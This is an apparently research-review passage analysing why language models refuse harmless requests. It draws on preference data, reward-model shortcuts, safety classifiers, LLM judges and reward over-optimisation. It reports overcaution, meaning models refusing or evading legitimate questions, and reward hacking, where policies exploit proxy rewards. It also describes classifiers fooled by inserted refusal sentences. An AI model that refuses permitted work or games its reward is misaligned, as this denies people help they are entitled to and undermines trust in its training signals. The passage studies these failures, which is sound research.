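Removing prompts with identity terms lowered refusal of safe prompts from 33.7% to 23.2% in GPT-2 large and from 26.0% to 21.4% in OPT, but Pythia's rate rose slightly, from 16.0% to 17.2%. The fall in GPT-2 large is too big to come only from the 25 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that ask about discrimination against a real group. Even if filtering had cut refusal of those from 100% to zero, the overall rate would have dropped by 10 points, slightly less than it did. Some other prompts may contain everyday identity terms such as "old", but filtering probably also reduced refusals of prompts with no identity term.

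One reason may be that the filter removed safety data. It deleted 6,724 pairs, about 4% of the dataset, or 16% of the harmless part if all of them came from there. The odds that GPT-2 large would refuse fell by about two fifths on both safe and unsafe prompts, as one would expect if the model had become less inclined to refuse anything. Deleting the same number of harmless-part pairs at random would have shown how much of the fall had to do with identity.

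Chehbouni and colleagues' comparison between groups is more convincing. They took the 25 safe XSTest questions about nonsensical discrimination against a real group and inserted each of the 50 identity terms, which made 1,250 prompts. After training on the full data, GPT-2 large refused 92% of these prompts when they named African Americans and 88% when they named Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The wording was otherwise the same for every group, so the questions' absurd premises cannot explain the 72-point gap, although they do make professing confusion a more reasonable reply here than to a question about contracts.

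The gap could still have more than one origin. The model hardly refused at all without the harmless data, so it learned to refuse from HH. But it may have learned to associate some groups with offensive text earlier, from the web pages used in pretraining, and HH may only have taught it to refuse where that association already existed. Filtering lowered refusals for almost every identity term, which suggests that the HH pairs contributed to the gap. However, filtering seems to have lowered refusals in general, which weakens this evidence.

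Raters might also react to how a prompt is written. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studies how reward models treat African American Language, a variety of English, and cites earlier work in which tweets in this variety were more likely to be labelled offensive. If raters share this prejudice, they may choose refusals more often when a harmless request is in African American Language, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn the pattern.

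Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs in mainstream English and on rule-based translations of those pairs into African American Language. The models picked the better response an average of 4 percentage points less often in the translations, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. All 17 also gave higher scores to mainstream English than to its translation. Clumsy translation may partly explain this second result, since speakers had rated the naturalness of text from one of the two translation tools at only 3 out of 5. On pairs written by people, six of the models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African American Language.

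None of these figures is a refusal rate, and a reward model can wrongly favour either a refusal or an answer. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model correctly scored the refusal higher when the request was in mainstream English, but scored the reply that disclosed the PIN higher when the request was in African American Language. The study suggests that reward models are less accurate on requests in this dialect, but it is not known whether this leads to more needless refusals.

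### What raters favour in other datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared chosen and rejected responses in seven datasets, including HH. Their method finds recurring differences between paired responses without anyone having to guess them in advance. A language model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one embedding in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then expresses each difference as a combination of about four from a set of 32 recurring features.

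Another language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, for example "refuses user's request". To check the description, a further model applies it to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with its measured values. A logistic regression then estimates how the feature changes a response's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in length. A change of −14 points means responses with the feature win about 43% of comparisons with responses that lack it, instead of 50%.

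The table shows the features most relevant to refusal. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset whose annotators judged both harmfulness and helpfulness. In PRISM, annotators from many countries discussed contentious topics with 21 different models. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users ask whatever they like and vote between two anonymous models.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate, in points |
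|---|---|---|
| HH | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH | Gives apologies, refusals or pleasantries instead of substance | −3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definite answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 |
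| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |

The HH raters favoured refusals of violent and illegal requests, as Anthropic wanted, but they disliked deflection just as much. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for evasion, and it also seems to conflict with the large share of non-answers that Chehbouni and colleagues found. One explanation is that Movva and colleagues analysed the helpful and harmless parts together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deflecting is equally common in both parts, and that it counts 25 points against a response in the helpful part and 16 points in its favour in the harmless part. The average over the whole dataset would then be about −14. Raters could therefore have rewarded non-answers to provocations and punished them elsewhere. The features also leave much of HH unexplained, achieving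 only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the HH labels, compared with 93% for LMArena.

The LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest mostly set a correct refusal of a toxic request against a response that fulfilled it, and voters overwhelmingly chose the response that fulfilled it. If refusals win about 34.5% of such comparisons, the formula from the previous section implies that training with β at 0.1 would divide the odds of refusing by about 600. In HH, a refusal of a violent or illegal request wins about 57% of comparisons, which would multiply the odds by about 17. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, whose labels push refusal rates in opposite directions, so the net effect depends on the proportions and on the kinds of request in each.

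These effects are all correlations, and raters may have disliked something else that refusals share, such as a preachy tone. But a reward model can learn from a correlation whatever its cause. Movva and colleagues tested how much these pairs matter by swapping the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then training a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B on the modified data. Swapping the labels raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

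A small number of labels can therefore determine how a reward model scores refusals. A small number of pairs that label needless refusals as better could plausibly teach a reward model to favour them, though the experiment did not test this. An overall safety score also does not show whether the relabelled model had begun to refuse harmless requests too often.

The labels also affect how developers compare their models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the LMArena rankings with the 1,000 labels swapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. A developer who trains for a high place in the original ranking has a reason to reduce refusals of every kind.

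### Why averages hide refusals of harmless prompts

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found refusals in 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses in HH, and concluded that refusal alone does not introduce a strong bias. They also gave reward models a signal for whether a response was a refusal. This raised the best model's ROC-AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, only from 0.74 to 0.76. A toxicity score raised it to 0.80.

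The refusal rate is implausibly high for a dataset made up mostly of requests for help with things like cooking. The likely reason is that Oprea and Bâra searched whole conversations rather than just the final replies. They give an average length of about 950 characters, but the final replies in HH average about 73 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 300 characters. The two conversations in a pair are usually identical up to the last reply, so a refusal in an earlier turn would count for both and could hide a real difference between the replies that the raters compared. The small gain from the refusal signal is somewhat better evidence, but it may have the same problem.

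Even a perfect count over the final replies would not show whether raters favour needless refusals, because it combines harmful and harmless prompts. In a hypothetical dataset, 80% of the pairs that compare a refusal with an answer might concern harmful prompts, with refusals winning 70% of those. If refusals also win 60% of the pairs on harmless prompts, they win 68% overall. If they win only 20% on harmless prompts, they still win 60% overall. Refusals win most pairs in both cases, but only in the first do raters prefer them on harmless prompts, which would teach a model to over-refuse.

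Separating needed from needless refusals requires knowing which prompts the developer wants answered, and HH does not label this. Its harmless part mixes questions about alphabet soup with requests for help committing violent crimes, and weights them equally. Movva and colleagues built their features from the responses alone, after finding that the prompts did not improve predictions of the raters' choices. Their refusal feature therefore covers both kinds of refusal, although the pairs in which it was strongest mostly involved toxic requests.

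The PRISM results come closest to a test on legitimate requests, because abortion and religion are contentious subjects but asking about them is rarely dangerous. Annotators strongly preferred informative answers to refusals and brief replies. They also favoured substantive responses to a question about abortion by 11 points, and marked down responses that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic by 14. So these raters did not reward evasion on the sensitive subjects where people often complain of over-refusal. This comparison is also limited, because Movva and colleagues used only the best- and worst-ranked of four models' responses, and the models that refused may have been worse in other ways.

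Evidence from ordinary users supports the same conclusion. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared cases where a chatbot refused a prompt with cases where it answered a nearly identical one. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, in which responses that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with 36% for other responses. But Kireyev's own study included only prompts that a moderation system rated at least slightly risky, so some of its users were presumably annoyed by refusals that the developer intended.

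Users do not always object when a model refuses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined what users wrote after a response in two large collections of conversations. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before a complaint than at other times. Praise was often for complying with an improper request. Training on this kind of feedback would be more likely to produce a model that complies too readily than one that over-refuses.

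People even seem to prefer a wrong answer to none. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the model had made up. Explaining an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. These results suggest that when refusals do win comparisons, they win because of the instructions raters receive or the poor quality of the alternative, not because people like being refused. Both problems were present in HH, where raters had to judge only harm and often chose between a non-answer and something offensive.

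Raters who are asked about ethics may still fail to tell a needed refusal from a needless one. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated how ethically appropriate the model's behaviour was. The way the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while whether the user's intent was good or bad accounted for 0.04%. If paid raters judge in the same way, their labels will show which styles of refusal and compliance they find acceptable, but little about which requests deserve an answer.

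## Do reward models rely on shortcuts that favour refusals?

Reward models do rely on shortcuts, but tests have not found a general shortcut towards refusal. Most reward models usually score an answer to a harmless request above a refusal. There are exceptions, and consistently scoring refusals higher on one class of harmless questions is enough to teach a policy to refuse them. Safety classifiers and LLM judges have their own weaknesses, which affect what a model learns when a developer uses their verdicts as the reward.

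### How an accurate reward model can learn a shortcut

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, and the annotators always chose the better response. In 700 pairs, the prompt is an everyday question without violent words, and neither response apologises. The other 300 prompts contain words such as "kill" or "shoot". Of those, 285 are dangerous requests, for which the annotators chose an apologetic refusal over a harmful answer. The remaining 15 are harmless, like the question about the Python process, and the annotators chose the answer over an apologetic refusal.

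A reward model could learn from these pairs to recognise danger. It could also learn a shortcut, adding points for an apology whenever the prompt contains a violent word. A model that used this shortcut and ranked the everyday pairs correctly would agree with 98.5% of the 1,000 labels, but it would get all 15 harmless prompts with violent words wrong. If every prompt in a test contained a violent word and half were harmless, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

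Training would do little to correct the shortcut. In the Bradley-Terry model, the apology bonus that best fits the 300 pairs is the natural logarithm of 285/15, or about 2.9 points. If the loss on the everyday pairs is negligible, the average loss over the dataset with this bonus is about 0.06, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores every response equally. Learning which requests are really dangerous could lower the loss by at most another 0.06.

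Real reward models also learn crude rules from small parts of their data. The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's HH dataset. The researchers looked for internal features that raised or lowered its scores, then edited responses to check the effects. Web links lowered the score so much that a response with a link scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris. A commenter on the post counted the HH pairs in which only one response had a link, and found the link in the rejected response 940 times and in the chosen one 199 times. These pairs make up less than 1% of the dataset but are a likely source of the link penalty.

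The words "I don't know" lowered the score too. On a prompt where "I don't know" was the intended reply, a joke scored higher. In HH, 230 pairs have these words only in the rejected response, and 165 have them only in the chosen response. This shortcut therefore penalises one common kind of non-answer. But the reward model also scored a correct answer much higher when the assistant added that the user was right and the assistant was wrong, so contrite wording can raise the score even when it is unwarranted. The examples were short and hand-written, and the reward model was weak even on its own training data, so a better one might not share these faults.

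### Shortcuts found in newer reward models

Long responses tend to contain more lists and technical terms, so it is hard to tell from ordinary responses which feature a reward model reacts to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built counterfactual pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite a response to add the feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that they would not mistake side effects of rewriting for the effect of jargon.

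The researchers made pairs of responses to 100 queries for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was compared with those of four reward models and three LLM judges. On average, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists too, so disagreement on lists was only about 15%. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The LLM judges chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

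All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one response used a list, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The raters therefore favoured jargon only slightly, but the reward models favoured it far more than people did. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature was labelled worse, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The data therefore contributed to the problem, although much of the disagreement remained.

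Fein and colleagues found related faults in some of the best reward models available in 2026. When a correct answer opened by admitting uncertainty, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6%. Moving the correct answer within a list of options changed accuracy by 2% to 28%. The scores also depended slightly on writing style. Responses typical of a particular language model earned systematically higher or lower rewards, with a correlation of about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

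Their results on length show that developers who try to remove a shortcut can overcorrect. An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to avoid that bias, favoured short ones and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Trying to stop a reward model from favouring refusals could likewise make it undervalue warranted refusals.

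Reward models also favour confidence when it carries no information. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to two copies of the same response, between 7 and 10 for one and between 0 and 3 for the other. The reward models they tested consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the response was good or bad.

None of these experiments tested refusals, and the biases they found would mostly work against a typical refusal. A stock refusal is short, contains no list and gives no definite answer, so a preference for length, lists or confidence would favour answering. A long refusal with headings and a list of support services could benefit from the same preferences, and so could a vague reply that avoids the question. A reward model that has learned to recognise one language model's style might also favour, or penalise, that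 model's standard refusal. The combined effect is hard to predict, so tests that compare refusals with answers directly give better evidence.

### Accuracy on harmless and dangerous requests

A reward model that always scored refusals higher would be right on every request that deserves a refusal and wrong on all the others. Benchmarks that report the two kinds of request separately can therefore reveal a bias towards refusing or answering, which a single safety score would hide.

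*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses 250 safe and 154 unsafe prompts from XSTest. Each safe prompt is paired with a good response that answers it and a bad one that refuses, and the reverse holds for unsafe prompts. The reward model is right if it scores the good response higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *CARMO* (2024), a study of LLM judges, reports results for general-purpose models on the same sets.

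| Model | Role | Safe prompts: answer ranked higher | Unsafe prompts: refusal ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Reward model | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Reward model | 89.2% | 97.4% |
| Starling-RM-7B | Reward model | 85.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 97.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 95.6% | 89.6% |
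| Llama-3.1-70B | LLM judge | 98.0% | 83.8% |

The four reward models made more mistakes in favour of refusing than in favour of answering. FsfairX, for example, scored the needless refusal higher on 27 of the 250 safe prompts, but scored the harmful answer higher on 4 of the 154 unsafe ones. Three of the four LLM judges erred in the other direction, and GPT-4o made few mistakes of either kind. The safe and unsafe sets contain different prompts and responses, so one may be harder than the other, but that would affect reward models and judges alike and cannot explain why they erred in opposite directions.

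The reward models' apparent lean towards refusal did not extend to the 136 questions that RewardBench takes from Do Not Answer, a collection of requests that models should decline. The same four models scored the refusal higher on only 57–62% of these questions. A general preference for refusing would have produced high scores on Do Not Answer as well, so it cannot explain both results. A shortcut that links frightening words with refusal might explain them if the Do Not Answer questions use milder language than XSTest, but RewardBench did not test this.

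A reward model with no overall lean can still favour refusals on particular questions. Starling-RM-7B scored the refusal higher on 36 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, about one in seven. These prompts are designed to look dangerous, so the share among everyday questions should be much lower. But if the errors cluster on one kind of question, such as harmless questions about killing computer processes, a policy could learn to refuse those questions while its average behaviour hardly changes.

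Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. Suppose a reward model scores the answer 0.1 points above the refusal on nine harmless prompts and 3 points below it on the tenth. Its accuracy is 90%, but the refusal scores 0.21 points higher on average. Because training on one prompt affects responses to others, the single large error could outweigh the nine small successes. A benchmark that reported average margins as well as accuracy would give a better indication of the likely effect on a policy.

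### When the refusal is better presented than the answer

RewardBench's good and bad responses can differ in length and formatting as well as in whether they refuse. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates refusal from these differences in style. It uses GPT-4o's answers to 157 safe prompts from XSTest, along with GPT-4o's refusals of the same prompts when given instructions that made it overcautious. Each answer and refusal has three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists.

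Each prompt has nine comparisons, because each version of the answer is compared with each version of the refusal. In the three "hard" comparisons, the refusal is longer or better formatted than the answer. The table shows how often three reward models scored the answer higher.

| Reward model | All nine comparisons | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 89.6% |
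| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 77.6% | 65.8% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 75.5% | 53.5% |

When a refusal of a harmless question was longer or better formatted than the answer, InternLM2 scored the refusal higher in nearly half of comparisons, so it did little better than guessing. This is the clearest sign in the benchmarks of a shortcut that can favour needless refusals. But the shortcut is a preference for style rather than for refusing, so it would also favour an answer that was better presented than the refusal. Since most stock refusals are brief, this preference would probably reduce over-refusal unless the policy learned to write long ones.

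The Skywork model's results suggest that refusals are easier to judge than many other responses. Across RM-Bench's four subjects (chat, safety, mathematics and code), it was right in 46.6% of the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. When the choice was between a needless refusal and an answer, it was right in 89.6%. A refusal differs from an answer much more visibly than a correct proof differs from a flawed one, so good formatting is less likely to hide the difference.

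Newer reward models score well on harder tests, but overall scores are weak evidence about refusal. The five models that Fein and colleagues studied averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2, which also covers subjects unrelated to safety. All the figures given here that separate safe from unsafe prompts are for models from 2024 or earlier, and current reward models may do better.

### How the user's motive and the type of refusal affect the score

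The benchmarks treat all refusals alike, but a model can decline in many ways. *Let Them Down Easy!*, whose user study found that people judged responses mainly by their form, also tested how five reward models and a GPT-4o judge scored five ways of responding. These were a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offered something related, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means a cooperative-sounding reply that gives general information but omits usable details without saying so.

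The researchers used 45 queries that look harmless and 440 that look harmful but can be legitimate in the right context. They scored the responses to each query once with no stated motive, once with a benign motive and once with a malicious one. For example, a user who asks how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers standardised the scores within each model before comparing them.

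Most of the reward models changed their scores substantially when the motive changed. On the harmless-looking queries, they mostly scored full or partial compliance higher when the motive was benign, and flat or explained refusals higher when it was malicious. A reward model that added points for refusing regardless of the request would not have reversed its ranking. The reversal shows that these models can use information about the user's purpose, although the test stated that purpose outright and real users rarely do.

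The reward models gave conflicting rankings on the harmful-looking queries. Two, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a reward model from the Tulu 2.5 family, ranked full compliance first even when the user had a malicious motive, while the others ranked it lower. This is evidence that reward models are inconsistent with one another rather than uniformly biased towards refusing. Two developers could train the same policy on the same prompts and move its refusal rate in opposite directions only because they chose different reward models.

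The reward models agreed more about partial compliance, which they often scored lowest of the four incomplete responses, though users liked it best. On a seven-point scale, users' average satisfaction with full compliance was about 5.5. Partial compliance lowered it by 1.4 points, an explained refusal by 2.7 and a flat refusal by 3.5. The researchers conclude that reward models undervalue the kind of refusal users prefer, and suggest that this partly explains why language models seldom use it.

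But the low scores may not be a mistake. The instructions for these replies called for vague or incomplete answers, and a reward model may reasonably score such an answer below a refusal that makes clear what is being withheld. On a harmless question, a vague or incomplete answer would itself be an over-refusal. The low score does harm when a request is ambiguous and general information is the best response. If a full answer gets a low reward and a partial answer gets a lower reward than a refusal, the policy will learn to refuse.

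GPT-4o wrote all the responses, one of each type for every query, so a type may have scored badly because GPT-4o wrote it badly. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, for instance, scored vague answers too high, whereas those in *Let Them Down Easy!* often gave a low score to partial compliance, the deliberately vague type. A reward model may treat the two differently because Bharadwaj and colleagues' vague answers made many broad claims, while partial compliance leaves out details a user needs. Researchers could also use counterfactual pairs here, keeping an answer's content fixed, adding or removing an apology, and measuring the change in score separately for safe and unsafe prompts.

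### Safety classifiers and LLM judges as rewards

Developers often use safety classifiers to screen a finished model's responses and LLM judges to evaluate them. Errors at this stage block harmless responses or distort test results, but they do not change what the model has learned. Errors can affect what a model learns if the developer uses the verdicts as rewards. The Qwen team used a safety classifier this way when it trained Qwen3-4B for safety alone, and the model learned to refuse almost everything. Developers may also use the verdicts to select training examples, which would pass on the errors less directly.

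Classifiers trained to recognise harmful responses can do well on some datasets by treating any sign of refusal as proof that a response is safe. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined one such training dataset, WildGuardMix, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A classifier that relies on this shortcut can misjudge a response that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful instructions anyway.

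To test whether classifiers had learned this shortcut, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" into harmful responses and changed nothing else. WildGuard, a classifier trained on WildGuardMix, had originally caught 67% of 282 harmful responses. The researchers then tried three wordings of a refusal at the start of each response. At least one wording changed WildGuard's verdict to harmless on 38% of the 282, which is more than half of the responses it had caught. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, changed the verdict on only 0.7%.

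The inserted words had a stronger effect on the classifier when they expressed a refusal more completely, so it was not just reacting to a single word. The fragment "fulfill your request" had no effect, "I cannot" changed the verdict on 4.6% of the responses, and the full sentence changed it on 21.4%.

The shortcut affected seven of the nine classifiers. In the three families with a small and a large version, the small one was more vulnerable by 6 to 7 percentage points on average. Two classifiers trained on another dataset, Aegis2, were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe responses that explain risks or suggest alternatives as well as refusing, so its "safe" label is less closely tied to refusal language. This is consistent with unbalanced data causing the shortcut, but the classifiers differ in other ways, and the researchers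 did not retrain one on a balanced version of the same data.

Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining. They suppressed a small set of internal components in the seven vulnerable classifiers, which cut the average share of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%. The classifiers still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before.

Used as a reward, such a classifier would most directly encourage harmful answers that contain a refusal. Its link to over-refusal is weaker. If the classifier already judges a harmless answer safe, adding a refusal or replacing the answer with one would not raise the reward. Refusing would earn a higher reward only if the classifier wrongly flagged harmless answers. Feng and colleagues inserted refusals only into harmful responses, so their results do not show how often the classifier makes this mistake.

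The pattern of those false alarms matters more than their number. Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe verdict and 0 otherwise, and the classifier never flags a refusal. If it flags 5% of the possible answers to every harmless question, the policy can learn to give one of the other 95%. By the formula for the best policy, a starting refusal rate of 2% then rises to at most about 2.1%, however strong the optimisation. But if the classifier flags every answer to 5% of the questions, only refusals earn the reward on those questions, and strong optimisation will make the policy refuse nearly all of them.

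The Skywork preference data include material from WildGuard, so the same imbalance may have reached some ordinary reward models. But preference data can also include harmless prompts where the answer is preferred to a refusal, and the Skywork reward model tested in RM-Bench scored answers to harmless prompts above refusals in 93% of comparisons. If this model learned to associate refusal with safety, the association was seldom strong enough to make it favour a needless refusal.

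LLM judges can also reward a needless refusal, even when instructed not to. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained models to use software tools safely, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model made four attempts at each task, and the judge compared every pair. An attempt earned 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, for a maximum of 3. The researchers instructed the judge that an agent should not refuse harmless tasks, and that helping was better than refusing in borderline cases.

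In one of the researchers' examples, the user asked for a summary of recent research on sound therapy, and the policy had access to a folder containing a relevant paper. In one attempt, the policy opened the paper and summarised it, which earned 2.5 points. In two others, it gave general information without looking in the folder, and earned 1 point and 0.5. In the fourth, it refused on the grounds that the request might involve medical advice. The refusal earned 2 points, more than either of the general answers.

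The training method compares each attempt with the average score of its group, which was 1.5 points here. So on the judge's scores alone, this update would make the refusal more likely and the two general answers less likely. Agarwal and colleagues say they chose the example to show that the judge was still sometimes too cautious, but a single example cannot show how common such rankings are. This case may be unusual, since in *CARMO*'s results GPT-4o ranked the answer above the refusal on 95% of the safe XSTest prompts. The judge was also biased by the order of the attempts. In one training run, it preferred whichever came first in about 60% of comparisons, which the researchers offset by randomising the order.

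The refusal may have scored highly as much because the other attempts were weak as because the judge was cautious. Both general answers discussed the supposed effects of particular frequencies without consulting the research the user had asked about, and a judge could reasonably mark them down for that. HH annotators had a similar problem when they had to choose between a non-answer and an offensive one. When the reward depends on comparisons within a group, a refusal can score well only because the policy's answers are still poor. If all three other attempts had summarised the paper, the refusal would probably have lost every comparison and received no reward.

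## Does optimising against a reward make models refuse more?

Reinforcement learning has made models refuse more in several experiments, sometimes even on harmless questions such as how to shoot a goal in football. In the clearest cases, the reward gave no credit for answering, or researchers had deliberately designed it to favour refusal. These experiments show that a bad reward can increase refusals, but not how often developers use one. The same kind of training produced models with few needless refusals when the reward or the mix of prompts was different.

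### How optimisation exploits reward errors

The evidence that optimisation exploits reward errors in general is older and stronger than the evidence about refusal. Comparing a proxy reward with human preferences throughout training takes a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This gold reward model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores during training.

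As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning is approximately

d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. A larger a means a faster early gain, and a larger b means that the proxy's errors reduce the gain sooner. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), the turning point. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.4 for b, it would peak at about 1.8 when the KL divergence reached 20, and would be back at zero when the divergence reached about 148. By the gold standard the policy would then be no better than before training, although its proxy reward would be higher than ever.

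The researchers also tried generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. The gold reward followed a similar formula, d × (a − b × d). They chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it later predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy would not produce a turning point. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in the proxy is then a gain in the gold reward, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but does not fall. The gold reward can fall only if training reaches responses on which the proxy is systematically wrong. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so the reward model learns to favour length and the policy ends up writing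 answers that are too long. The apology bonus described earlier could distort a policy in the same way.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data reduced over-optimisation. A KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

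These curves do not measure refusal, and they can hide an increase in it because the gold reward is averaged over many prompts. Suppose training raises the gold reward by 0.2 on 95% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 5%, where the model has begun to refuse needlessly. The average still rises by 0.09, so needless refusals can increase well before the turning point. The experiment also leaves out label bias, because the gold model both supplied the labels and served as the standard of success. If it had given high scores to needless refusals, they would have counted as improvements.

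Later work has found similar patterns with other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same law as a starting point to study how the turning point depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from Qwen3-VL, a recent family of models that process both images and text, to answer questions about charts. They rewarded only the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold, while a judge's ratings of the responses declined.

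### Anthropic's evasive assistants

Some of the first assistants Anthropic trained on its HH data over-refused. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, which greatly limited their usefulness. Anthropic concluded that it had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. When it separated the reward scores by type of prompt, the scores on helpfulness prompts were still within the range of the comparison data, which suggested there was room to raise them.

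Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The original mix of prompts had evidently contributed to the problem, because changing it helped without changing the score the reward model would give any response. The labels probably contributed too, because crowdworkers had marked only the more harmful of two replies. The data therefore showed what to avoid but not what a good response to a sensitive question looks like. Anthropic hoped to fix this by asking workers to choose the best possible response instead.

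*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, December 2022) describes the models trained on HH as often evasive, with stock replies such as "I can't answer that". It also reports a decline that resembles Gao and colleagues' turning point, but in ratings from people instead of a gold reward model. Crowdworkers compared models' replies to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the HH model's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of training. Anthropic had told them to prefer a thoughtful, transparent reply to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless, and suspected that the rating fell because the model was becoming increasingly evasive.

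The reward model was trained on labels from workers who had different instructions and had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. The policy may therefore have kept improving by those workers' standard while getting worse by the new one. If so, optimisation was amplifying a bias in the labels rather than exploiting errors in the reward model.

Anthropic only suspected that growing evasiveness caused the decline, and some of it may have had another cause. The rating of a model trained only for helpfulness also fell, probably because the model became more willing to help with requests such as making anthrax. Many prompts in the comparison were dangerous, and refusing those is not over-refusal, even when the reply is curt and unhelpful.

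Anthropic trained another model with reinforcement learning, using harmlessness preferences from a language model that applied written principles, and that model was almost never evasive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that optimising for harmlessness must lead to evasion. It suggests that which responses are labelled as better matters more than the optimisation itself.

### Refusals of plainly harmless questions

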